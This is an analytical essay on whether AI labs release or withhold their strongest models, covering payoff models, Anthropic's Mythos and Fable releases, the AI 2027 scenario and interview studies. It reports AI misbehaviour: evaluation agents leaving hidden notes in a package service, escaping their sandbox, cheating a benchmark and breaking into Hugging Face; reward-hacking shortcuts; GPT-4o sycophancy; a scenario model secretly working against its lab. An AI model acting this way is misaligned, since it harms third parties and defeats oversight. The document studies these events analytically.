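| **A withholds** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

If both labs release, they compete on price and earn 3 each. If only one releases, it wins the other's customers and earns 5, while the other earns 1. If both withhold, they keep selling their older models, save the cost of a launch and earn 4 each.

Lab A does better by releasing, whether or not Lab B releases. It earns 3 instead of 1 if B releases, and 5 instead of 4 if B withholds. The same is true for B, so both release and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 4 if both had withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

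A lab can also use a withheld model for its own research, an advantage it partly loses by selling the model because rivals can buy the same help. If this advantage adds 2.5 to the payoff from withholding, a lab that withholds gets 3.5 when its rival releases and 6.5 when its rival withholds. Releasing still gives it only 3 and 5, so each lab now withholds whatever the other does.

Between these cases, the outcome depends on what each lab expects. Let r be the research value of withholding. Lab A prefers to withhold against a rival that releases if

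1 + r > 3, so r > 2

and against a rival that withholds if

4 + r > 5, so r > 1

If r is 1.5, a lab should release when it expects the other to release and withhold when it expects the other to withhold. Either pattern can then last, and labs could move from one to the other without any change in the models, perhaps after only a few public statements. As AI gets better at research, r should rise, so labs that have always released could start withholding quite suddenly.

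Repetition can also help two labs hold back. Suppose r is zero, the labs face this choice with every new model, and each promises to release forever once the other does. A lab that breaks the arrangement earns 5 once and 3 from then on, while one that keeps it earns 4 every time. If d is how much a lab values the next round compared with this one, it keeps the arrangement when

4/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + 3d/(1 − d), so d ≥ ½

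That condition is fairly easy to meet, but two others are harder. Each lab must be able to tell whether the other is holding back a model, and there must be no third lab ready to take their customers. The real market fails at least the second of these, since Big Technology counts as many as seven labs near the top. Competition authorities might also object if two companies agreed not to sell their best products.

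The labs' behavior has largely matched the first table. Business Today points out that Amodei called for the industry to slow the release of new capabilities, but Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The company wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic also warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

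### Holding a model in reserve

Unlike the two equal labs in the example, a lab with a clear lead can sell a model slightly better than its rivals' and keep a much better one in reserve. When a rival catches up, the lab can release the stronger model and be ahead again. Until then, it can use that model for its own work, and rivals have less to copy.

A reserve could also discourage newcomers. Suppose that a company must spend $10 billion to build a competitive model. It would earn $16 billion if the leader has nothing better and nothing at all if the leader answers with a stronger model. If q is the chance that the leader has such a model, the newcomer's expected profit in billions is

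16 × (1 − q) − 10

This is positive only if q is below 37.5%. The leader therefore doesn't need to release its reserve to keep the newcomer out, as long as the newcomer thinks the reserve probably exists. Intel may have held such a position over AMD for years, when AMD could compete but risked Intel responding with improvements it hadn't yet sold.

A model held in reserve can deter a newcomer only if the newcomer knows about it. A lab that announces mathematical results from an unreleased model shows competitors, intentionally or not, that it could respond to them.

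Holding back its strongest model, however, costs the leading lab some revenue. Suppose the best rival model scores 60 on some index and customers pay in proportion to how far a model is ahead of it. A lab that sells a model scoring 62 and withholds one scoring 66 collects a third of the premium it could have had. Withholding the stronger model makes sense only if it is worth more to the lab when used internally, or if selling it would help rivals catch up sooner.

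The evidence doesn't suggest that any lab had a reserve large enough to scare others off. Model 2, the withheld model outsiders know most about, led on general ability by about a month's progress. Google, Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese labs have kept spending on their own models, and some of them have reasons to continue even if they never lead. Google wants AI in its search engine, and governments may pay for a domestic model to avoid depending on a foreign one. A threat to wipe out a newcomer's profits has little effect if the newcomer isn't mainly trying to profit from selling access.

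### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026 is the best available test of how long a lab holds back under pressure. In April it announced Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations. On 28 May it announced a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) reported the round together with a promise to release a Mythos model widely "in coming weeks". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June.

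The general public therefore waited about nine weeks from the announcement, and about fifteen from when Anthropic's staff started using an early version. Nine weeks is a little longer than the median lead on Epoch's index. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so Anthropic held back one model permanently and a class of abilities for about two months.

Anthropic made the promise when it announced new investment, but the timing may not mean that investors pushed for it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* contrasted the company's warnings with its plans. Anthropic had already said in April, however, that it wanted to sell such models once it had better safeguards, so it may simply have kept to its own schedule. Companies also tend to save good news for the day they announce a funding round.

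Anthropic also had plenty of customers, and it told Fortune that demand had stretched its computing infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. A lab that can't serve all its customers loses little by withholding one expensive model, because it can use the chips for other paying work. New compute deals, including one under which Anthropic reportedly pays Elon Musk's xAI $1.25 billion a month, then made a wide release easier to support. The two months of restraint show that a lab will wait while demand exceeds supply, but they are weaker evidence of what a lab would do if it had idle chips and was losing customers to a rival.

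Anthropic sold Fable 5 but let only selected organisations use Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Willison reported on 10 June that their shared system card also disclosed limits on Fable's help with developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic meant these limits to go unnoticed by customers, so Fable would give less effective help instead of refusing or switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

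Anthropic's reason for the policy was that recent models could speed up their own development, and it didn't want to help the companies most willing to break its terms. Willison disliked a model that silently corrupted its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic, which had the top model, would keep using it for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He thought a lab that really wanted to slow AI's self-improvement should bar its own staff from using the top model for that work and give everyone else access. Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread protest from researchers.

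The limits would have let Anthropic earn almost all of Fable's revenue and keep much of the research advantage. The affected customers accounted for very little use, so the limits failed because of reputation. A lab that openly refused such requests might meet less resistance, but rivals' engineers would know when to switch to another model.

Access to Fable 5 was later suspended, but by 1 September Anthropic was selling its successor, Fable 5.1, to everyone. A lab can reverse the general release of a model that runs on its own servers, so it can more easily give in to commercial pressure and release a model it is unsure about.

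OpenAI reportedly dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra while it was seeking new investment and Anthropic was about to list its shares. This suggests that a lab will accept some commercial harm because of a safety problem, at least when it expects to have a replacement within weeks.

### Recruitment, reputation and user data

Several weaker pressures also favour release. Researchers like others to see and use their work, and some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected a culture of boasting, along with leaks by insiders, to make secrecy difficult. A lab that only used its models internally might find it harder to hire, particularly if it couldn't show candidates what they would be working on. Staff also hold shares whose value depends heavily on sales. However, some employees would rather labs held models back, as the fears reported by Mills show, and a lab that releases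 something they consider dangerous may lose them.

Labs have less reason than they once did to release a model for the sake of their reputation. A lab needs to convince investors, customers and governments that it is near the frontier, but it can do that by announcing a mathematical proof or a gold-medal score from an unreleased model. The benefit fades if the lab keeps announcing results and never sells a model that good, because outsiders start to wonder what is wrong with the model or how much it costs to run.

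User data is a steadier reason to release. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) lists improving models through customer feedback as part of Anthropic's growth strategy. Seeing where a model fails on customers' tasks can help a lab decide what to train next. A lab can collect some of this data from the older models it still sells, but it won't learn how its newest model fails on work the older ones can't attempt. Collecting data can also drive customers away. Mowshowitz includes Fable's "data retention issues" among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter.

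### Labs with a rich parent

A lab inside a large company should find it easier to give up sales. Anthropic told investors that "substantially all" of its revenue comes from its AI tools, whereas Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising. Google could keep its best model to itself and still pay its researchers. It would also profit from Anthropic's sales, because its parent company, Alphabet, owns nearly 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $149 billion at the offering price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Google also rents Anthropic chips and resells Claude.

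But a company that doesn't depend on sales is freer to do what suits the rest of its business, which often means spreading AI widely. Google can put its model into Search, its office software, Android and the Chrome browser, and Sacra reports that its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August. A model that improves those products reaches the public even if developers can't buy it. Meta has a history of giving models away, and participants in Field and colleagues' study mentioned its open culture as a reason to expect companies to behave differently. Big Technology describes the AI efforts of Google, Meta and SpaceX as "profit-insensitive" and counts them among the reasons the frontier is crowded. It expects this crowding to make the best models less valuable to sell.

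Parent companies' wealth has limits too. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion in its largest ever share sale, while investors were already uneasy about spending on data centres. Meta's new shareholders will want to see results from the spending. A model that improves advertising could satisfy them without being sold, but a long period without visible results might not.

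Google took its time with its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz described it as still in its evaluation period when Anthropic published its prospectus in late October. He thought it was almost certainly weaker than Opus 5.5, because otherwise people would have been talking about it loudly. Google may have been patient because it could wait without serious harm, or because Argon wouldn't have won many customers from Anthropic anyway.

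## Forecasts in which the strongest models stay internal

Google can delay releasing a model because it has advertising revenue. In several forecasts from 2025, labs hold back their strongest models for another reason, which is that using them for research has become more valuable than selling them. The most detailed of these forecasts is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month account of AI overtaking human ability. Its authors, one of them a former OpenAI researcher, drew on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

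*AI 2027* follows a fictional American lab called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They considered their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and all the models that OpenBrain withholds appear in the 2027 part.

| OpenBrain's model | In use inside the company | What the public gets |
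|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | The model itself in early 2026, and a much cheaper Agent-1-mini in late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nothing |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | A smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Nothing, but a leak reveals it in October |
| Agent-5 (in one of two endings) | November 2027 | The model itself in 2028 |

### Agent-1 and the releases of 2026

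In the AI 2027 scenario, competition determines when OpenBrain releases its models. Agent-1 is good at many things but best at AI research, and it speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. OpenBrain sells it anyway, because several competitors' models, including one with open weights, have matched or passed OpenBrain's previous public model. When competitors seem to be catching up again, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much.

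Labs behaved much like this in 2026. Anthropic followed GPT-6 Astra with Opus 5.5 within weeks, and late in the year OpenAI sold a strong model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at about a quarter of the cost per task of the larger model in its family. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected releases to come faster than the story shows, and they did. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 between July and November.

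*AI 2027* was less accurate about secrecy. In it, OpenBrain cites its models' skill at AI research as a reason to tell the public less, so public understanding falls further behind the frontier. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published their own measurements of how much of their research AI was doing, which OpenBrain would not have done.

### The models that OpenBrain keeps

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. The safety team finds that, if the model escaped, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for withholding the model, but AI 2027 puts scare quotes around "responsibly" when describing the decision and adds that the company wants to focus on its own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland give two further reasons. Agent-2 is still improving quickly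 with more training, so there is no obvious moment to launch it, and labs usually need a few months to get from internal results to a release. About 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do.

Labs began to withhold models about nine months earlier than forecast for Agent-2, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic also cited danger as its reason, but a model of the same class became public in June. Anthropic's Model 2 resembles Agent-2 more closely, since its lead was largest on a measure of research ability and staff used it heavily. However, Anthropic disclosed the model's existence and some of its scores.

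In the scenario forecast AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a model that codes better than any human. OpenBrain plans to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future, so its safety team spends less effort on preventing customer misuse. The company has promised to show models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute does not see Agent-3. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since defined "deploy" in much the same way.

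In the AI 2027 scenario, other American companies release models in July 2027 that are almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that OpenBrain distils the smaller model so that serving customers won't slow the company's own work. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he expects companies to release few new models while AI is rapidly improving itself, because they would rather use the resources to go faster.

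In AI 2027, outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before launch and find that, after some retraining on public data, it can guide amateurs in designing a biological weapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway, relying on safeguards that hold as long as the model stays on its own servers. By then Agent-3 is four months old. During those months, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress four to ten times faster, so the company makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 to 40 months at the old pace.

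In AI 2027, OpenBrain sells only smaller models after Agent-1, until it no longer has anything to protect. No lab in the scenario sells a dangerous model to the public with its riskiest abilities restricted, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress 50-fold and secretly works against the company. The public learns that it exists when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of executives and officials then votes on whether to keep using it. In the race ending, one of two, the committee keeps Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 to serve its own ends. Senior politicians and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 from December 2027, while other people in government, business and the media choose from software and small AIs it designed. Everyone gets access in 2028, after a safety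 case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that Agent-5 refuses malicious requests. By then it controls OpenBrain's computers, so release no longer affects the outcome.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and uses a more transparent model, Safer-1, for research. Safer-1 makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect the lead, the president uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, and it has no domestic competitors left to push it into a release.

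### What 25 researchers expected

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined what a fictional company would do. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about what real labs would do. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

The interviewers also asked about models that can significantly speed up AI research, and 20 people gave a clear answer. Ten expected labs to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of those thought it would depend on the company. Participants generally used "internal" to mean unavailable to the public, though not necessarily to the government.

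| Reason | Supports | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving a competitive advantage | Keeping the model | 12 |
| Limited compute | Keeping the model | 10 |
| Security, and fear of abilities spreading | Keeping the model | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Release | 6 |
| Customers' expertise in other fields | Release | 4 |
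| Secrets would get out anyway | Release | 3 |

Each interview could include several reasons, sometimes on both sides. Reasons for release came up 30 times and reasons for keeping a model internal 28 times, so the arguments were much more evenly split than the predictions. Participants cited competition both ways. Some thought a lab would keep a model to avoid helping its rivals, while others thought a lab that held back while its rivals were selling would be at too great a disadvantage.

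These numbers are a poor guide to the views of researchers in general because the sample is unrepresentative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14% agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who have published on AI improving itself, or who agree to spend an hour discussing it, probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues. The interviewers tried to correct for this by asking participants to suggest others who would disagree with them. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

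The study isn't independent of *AI 2027* either. Before the question about release, the interviewer asked participants a standard question about whether they had read the scenario, and described it to anyone who hadn't.

Claude sorted people into those who expected internal use, those who expected release and those in between. A separate instance read each anonymised transcript and could choose "unsure". Its instructions also included the type of organisation the person worked for, which might have influenced it in borderline cases. The lead author identified the reasons alone, so there is no second reading to compare with his. With 20 clear answers, two or three doubtful classifications could change the results considerably.

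The prediction is also hard to score. Field and colleagues told participants they meant AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 fit that description and are both on sale, so read literally, the forecast of the ten who expected internal use has been wrong so far. But many participants described a progression from tools that speed up researchers to systems that run whole research projects alone. If the ten had the later systems in mind, their forecast hasn't been tested yet.

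### Apollo Research's prediction

Also in April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that labs would use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, "possibly for the entirety of their service period". They expected labs to reduce outside access gradually as the systems improved.

The prediction that labs will keep their strongest models internal depends on two conditions. AI has to be able to replace the labs' own researchers, so that internal use earns more than sales. The race also has to be "winner takes all", meaning that the first lab to build human-level AI gains a lead that others can't close. Under these conditions, it makes sense to deny competitors both access to the model and information about it.

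The second condition, that AI has winner-takes-all economics, is the weaker one. Stix and colleagues support it by citing the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which attributes these economics to high training costs and low costs per query. A leader can therefore serve a large market quickly, which is a reason to sell a model widely. A race would give labs a reason to withhold models only if each model helped a lab build the next one so much faster that the others never caught up.

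Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence about what labs were doing. They give three examples of delayed release: GPT-4, which spent six months inside OpenAI; Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech model kept internal for more than a year; and an Anthropic model that, according to an employee, was as good as ChatGPT six months before ChatGPT came out. They also give two examples of exclusive internal use: Meta's tool for writing software tests, which does one narrow job, and the plan of Safe Superintelligence, which had not yet built its product.

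### The case against delaying release

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since argued that delaying release can itself be dangerous. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on its notes blog, begins with a simplified account of how an AI might seize power. A lab uses a model internally, and the model helps build a more capable successor, which takes over once it is public if it is able and inclined to. On this account, it seems sensible to test models at the point of release and hold back any that fail.

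According to the post, a successor's goals depend on the model that built it. If a model with bad goals is already running a lab's research, testing its successor before release comes too late. The successor might fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people who decide on its release, or escape. Competition and the model's usefulness would also make it hard to withhold for long.

Delaying release also has drawbacks. It widens the gap between what labs have and what everyone else understands, leaves the most powerful tools with a few people, and keeps them from outside safety researchers. The post tentatively advises labs not to delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it favors public release before labs use them for that research.

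The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, while its effect over one to five years is unclear. It suggests that the biggest drawback of release may be that rivals can use the model for their own research or distil it, which would speed up AI progress everywhere and shrink the leader's advantage.

The best reply starts from that last concession. Selling a model doesn't change the goals of the copies already working inside the lab. It helps only indirectly, if outsiders notice a problem and get the lab to act. It also speeds up the competitors whose pressure makes labs reluctant to slow down. Someone who accepts the post's account of the danger could therefore focus entirely on rules for internal use and leave labs free to delay release.

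A delay can also be useful. AI Frontiers describes the months before release as a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview this way. The post argues that Anthropic should have released it soon after training because it posed little risk of a global catastrophe. But Anthropic was mainly worried about cyberattacks, and the risk of a wave of attacks on hospitals would be a good reason to wait even if the harm fell far short of a global catastrophe. The post reasonably counters that a long delay followed by a sudden large release could leave people less prepared than a series of small steps.

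Events since mid-2026 support the post's main worry more than one of its policy conclusions. The author assumed that internal use causes no direct harm, and so feared that making labs liable for harm would delay release without affecting internal use. Weeks later, OpenAI discovered that its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which is the kind of harm that liability could cover.

### What the forecasts depend on

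How much a lab gains by keeping its strongest model internal depends mostly on how much the model speeds up its research. In the AI 2027 scenario, by August 2027 AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms 25 times and its Chinese rival's ten times. At those rates, OpenBrain's lead grows each month by 15 months of progress at the pace without AI. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that its own speed-up was less than two times. If it was 1.8 times and a rival's was 1.7, Anthropic gained about three days of such progress on that rival each month.

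Such large speed-ups may not come soon, or last. In July 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. Eleven of Field and colleagues' interviewees named compute as a possible limit on automating research. Kokotajlo and colleagues also note that if human researchers would take five to ten years to find all the remaining improvements, a 100-fold speed-up could use them up within weeks. After that, the leader would gain less from keeping the model to itself.

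The forecasts also assume few close rivals. OpenBrain can go from January to July 2027 without releasing anything better than Agent-1-mini because nobody else has a better model to sell. In reality, the median lead on Epoch's index lasts about seven weeks. A lab that released a new model whenever rivals caught up, as OpenBrain does, would have to do so several times a year.

Financial pressure never forces OpenBrain to release a model in *AI 2027*. The scenario gives the company $35 billion of revenue and $40 billion of compute costs in 2026, and mentions no trouble with investors during the six months without a new model. Anthropic alone took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and it has promised its suppliers $895 billion. Higher revenue makes it easier to pay for research, but a lab that has committed that much future income to suppliers has more to lose if customers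 leave.

Governments could either stop labs from keeping their strongest models internal or restrict the release of those models. Seven of the interviewees thought governments might stop labs from keeping research-capable models to themselves. "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them," said one researcher at a frontier company. In 2026 the US government instead delayed releases. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model, and it had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities. GPT-5.6 went on public sale on 9 July, and Anthropic's models also returned. In *AI 2027*, the White House wants to stay ahead of China, so it tightens security around OpenBrain and rejects trailing companies' calls to slow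 it down. Close allies get limited access to Agent-3, while the public gets only the smaller version.

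## What happens to market feedback when the strongest model is not sold

In *AI 2027*, most people can judge OpenBrain's work only by Agent-3-mini, and they learn about Agent-4 from a leak. When a lab sells its strongest model, the lab and the public learn much more from customers. Withholding the model reduces some kinds of this market feedback more than others.

### What customers contribute

Lost sales hurt a lab more than any other market feedback, but they are the least informative. Customers who leave rarely say why, so the lab has to guess. Observers still disagree, for example, about why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Complaints are more informative because a customer can describe what the model did, but a lab can ignore a complaint that nobody else repeats.

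Labs can invite outside testers whether or not they plan to sell a model, so withholding it needn't end that kind of feedback. While a model is on sale, independent researchers can pay for access without an invitation, choose their own questions and publish what they find. If the lab withholds the model, it decides who can study it. Journalists lose the chance to try the model and depend on company announcements and on staff who are willing to talk, as Mills did.

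The sheer number of uses matters because some failures are rare. Suppose a model fails badly once in two million tasks. If a lab's staff give it 150,000 tasks a day, the failure occurs about every 13 days. If customers give it 50 million, it occurs 25 times a day. Most people who run into a failure don't report it, so

reports per day = tasks per day × chance of failure × share of failures that someone reports

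If people report one failure in a hundred, customers produce a report every four days and the staff produce one every 3.7 years.

A lab can make up much of the difference by having software read every transcript. If the software catches every failure, the lab learns of one about every 13 days, which may be soon enough. But internal use can't reveal failures in tasks that the staff never attempt. AI researchers ask a model to write code and run experiments, and are less likely to ask it whether to leave a spouse or stop taking a medicine.

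| Form of withholding | Feedback on the strongest model that continues | Feedback that the lab loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Staff use and invited testers, then everything else after release | Nothing permanently, but it may arrive when the lab already has a stronger model |
| Limited release | Partners' purchases and complaints, staff use, invited testers | Most independent research, first-hand press reports and most kinds of use |
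| Smaller or distilled version | Staff use and invited testers | Everything from customers, except what they learn from the smaller model that also holds for the larger one |
| Same model with stronger safeguards | Nearly everything about the guarded version | Reports on what the model does without the safeguards |
| Permanent internal use | Staff use, invited testers and leaks | Everything from customers |

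### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, and this one added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked useful on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

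Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no specific test. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

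OpenAI monitored how people used the model over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the rollback as a response to users. Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. He thought OpenAI's first explanation was thin but found it notable that the company had published one. OpenAI published a detailed account two days later.

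Customers helped cause this fault as well as fix it. Their ratings probably pushed the model towards flattery, and their approval in the trial persuaded OpenAI to launch it. A thumbs-up records only that one person liked one answer, whereas someone who complains publicly may have noticed a pattern over many conversations, including other people's. A lab that collects users' ratings but ignores their complaints could therefore end up with a worse model than one that collects neither.

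OpenAI also said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Staff who used the model for programming might not have noticed that it encouraged impulsive decisions. Wide use revealed the problem, but some customers may have taken the advice before OpenAI withdrew the model.

### A reversal in 2026

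The closest case from 2026 is Anthropic's policy of quietly making Claude Fable 5 less helpful to people developing frontier models. As with GPT-4o, the model was on sale, and public objections, in this case from researchers, led the lab to reverse its decision soon after release.

But the GPT-4o fault was an accident that people noticed in use, whereas Anthropic chose its policy and disclosed it in the system card. Customers would have had trouble discovering the limits themselves, because they were applied silently and rarely. The protest worked because the company had disclosed the policy and the people who read about it were customers whose work was at stake.

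In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects to the policy, but he thinks the real problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. This objection is stronger for a model that stays internal, because the lab can change its rules for using the model without customers hearing about it. Those rules cover which tasks staff may leave to the model unsupervised and how much of the model's work a person checks.

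### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work offline and could install software only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents learned to leave notes for one another in Artifactory and to make it fetch things from the internet. They then used that access to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of this.

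The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Most agents already had the right answer, because they had worked out from public code how to produce it. They had also read that the test checks how a model found its answer, so they kept looking for a better solution to submit. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, and breaking into Hugging Face gained the agents nothing.

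Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left the first note in Artifactory | Nobody known |
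| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet | One OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing | OpenAI's security staff, whose leaders did not know about the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
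| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, though nobody had identified the attacker |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to its agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible | The public |

Outsiders first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which had found the intrusion with AI software that separates real security signals from daily noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model powered it. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI admitted its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI might have traced its agents to Hugging Face without the victim's announcement,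 since an alarm about its own systems had prompted the investigation.

In July, OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, and a more capable "pre-release" model, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, it said the second model was for internal research only and comparable in scale to Sol. Both descriptions may be accurate, but nobody outside OpenAI could use the model to check them.

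Hugging Face's announcement also contains an ordinary customer complaint. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and passed the complaint on to the commercial models' developers. They could complain about those models by name but could say very little about the model that had attacked them.

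OpenAI's admission was followed by others. Axios reports that Meta, like Anthropic, then disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing.

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within about four days of releasing it. In the message board case, about eight weeks passed between when an OpenAI team first saw the board and when the company discovered what its agents had done with it. The comparison is a little unfair, because flattery is visible in everyday conversations and the break-in began inside a test. But the agents' hiding explains only part of the delay, since OpenAI staff twice saw the activity and did not understand how serious it was.

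### The lab as its own customer

A lab might not need outside customers to find its model's faults, because its own staff rely on the model all day and can be very demanding users. Staff can also learn things that no customer can. OpenAI can read a model's intermediate reasoning, rerun a failed task and study the training that came before it. When it applied its current monitoring software to the July records, it concluded that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that internal use may help a lab judge whether a model is aligned, though it favors doing this in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

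The objection is persuasive for faults that waste the staff's time, such as faked experiments, but much weaker for harm to other people. The ExploitGym agents did not make OpenAI's work noticeably worse until they overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI treated that as a security problem in one service. On 27 June the on-call staff had to decide whether suspicious activity justified interrupting an evaluation. Interrupting it would have delayed OpenAI's work, while most of the harm from continuing eventually fell on another company that had no say in the decision.

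Training may have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of tools and search for hidden files became more common during one training run, which sometimes rewarded them. One agent that was meant to recreate a program exploited a flaw to copy the original and received a high reward. A paying customer might also have been happy with the copy. Staff and customers don't reliably object to a shortcut that gives them what they asked for, unless it harms someone else who complains.

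Unlike customers, employees who distrust a model also can't switch to a rival's. They have to persuade colleagues who want to finish the next model. OpenAI overruled its testers when they had doubts about GPT-4o.

Labs can become more demanding, as OpenAI did after the break-in became public. It now requires models' reasoning to be monitored in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. In the most serious cases, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alarm would probably have ended differently under that rule if staff had classed it as serious.

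### Whether a public model reveals the hidden one

Related models often behave alike, so customers who test a weaker version may be indirectly testing the stronger one. The Hugging Face case offers some support for this, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model, reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset.

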